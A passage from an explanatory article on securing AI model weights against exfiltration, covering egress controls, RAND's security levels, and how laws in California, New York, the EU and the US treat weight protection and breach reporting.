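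The original catalogue deals with outgoing traffic mainly under "boundary protection". An organisation can use it to require:

- default-deny rules, with exceptions only for approved connections;
- proxies for traffic to outside networks;
- measures against exfiltration, such as comparing traffic with its expected volume and looking for steganography;
- regular tests in which staff try to get data out.

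A separate control covers monitoring outgoing communications for unusual activity. The catalogue applies to every kind of organisation, so it doesn't specify a daily cap on outgoing data based on the size of an AI company's weights. RAND's original 2024 framework made a hardware-enforced cap part of SL4. A company could therefore reach SL3 mainly by restricting where data may go and watching how much leaves.

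RAND's figure of six to 12 months is short compared with the years of preparation needed for SL5, but it is an estimate rather than a record of how long companies have taken. Anthropic's experience suggests that keeping controls free of exceptions takes longer than installing them. When it announced ASL-3, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do.

### What the law requires

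California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders. They must follow what they published or risk a fine. But the act doesn't set a minimum level of security or mention egress limits. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

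The EU's AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the facilities that house them. Developers can use the EU's 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both the code and the Californian act. Its list of security measures follows the code's categories: protecting weights, hardening the software that can reach them, managing insider risk and testing the controls.

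The code comes closest to an egress limit when it suggests limiting the rate of output from software that can access unreleased weights. OpenAI says it limits the rate of such access. However, a company could limit each program separately without capping the total output that leaves a building, so this approach has the same weakness as limits on individual servers.

The two US federal measures that dealt most directly with weights did not last. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed weights, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

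Other industries have stronger enforcement. RAND studied how regulators in nuclear power, chemicals and health care get companies to follow security standards, to see what AI companies and the US government could copy. Roughly speaking, California lets an AI developer choose its own standard and then report on itself, which a nuclear operator can't do.

The rules also differ on what a company has to report after a theft. Under the EU code, developers agree to report serious breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of them. California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Under California's rule, a company might never have to report a theft by an intelligence agency that quietly used the model for research.
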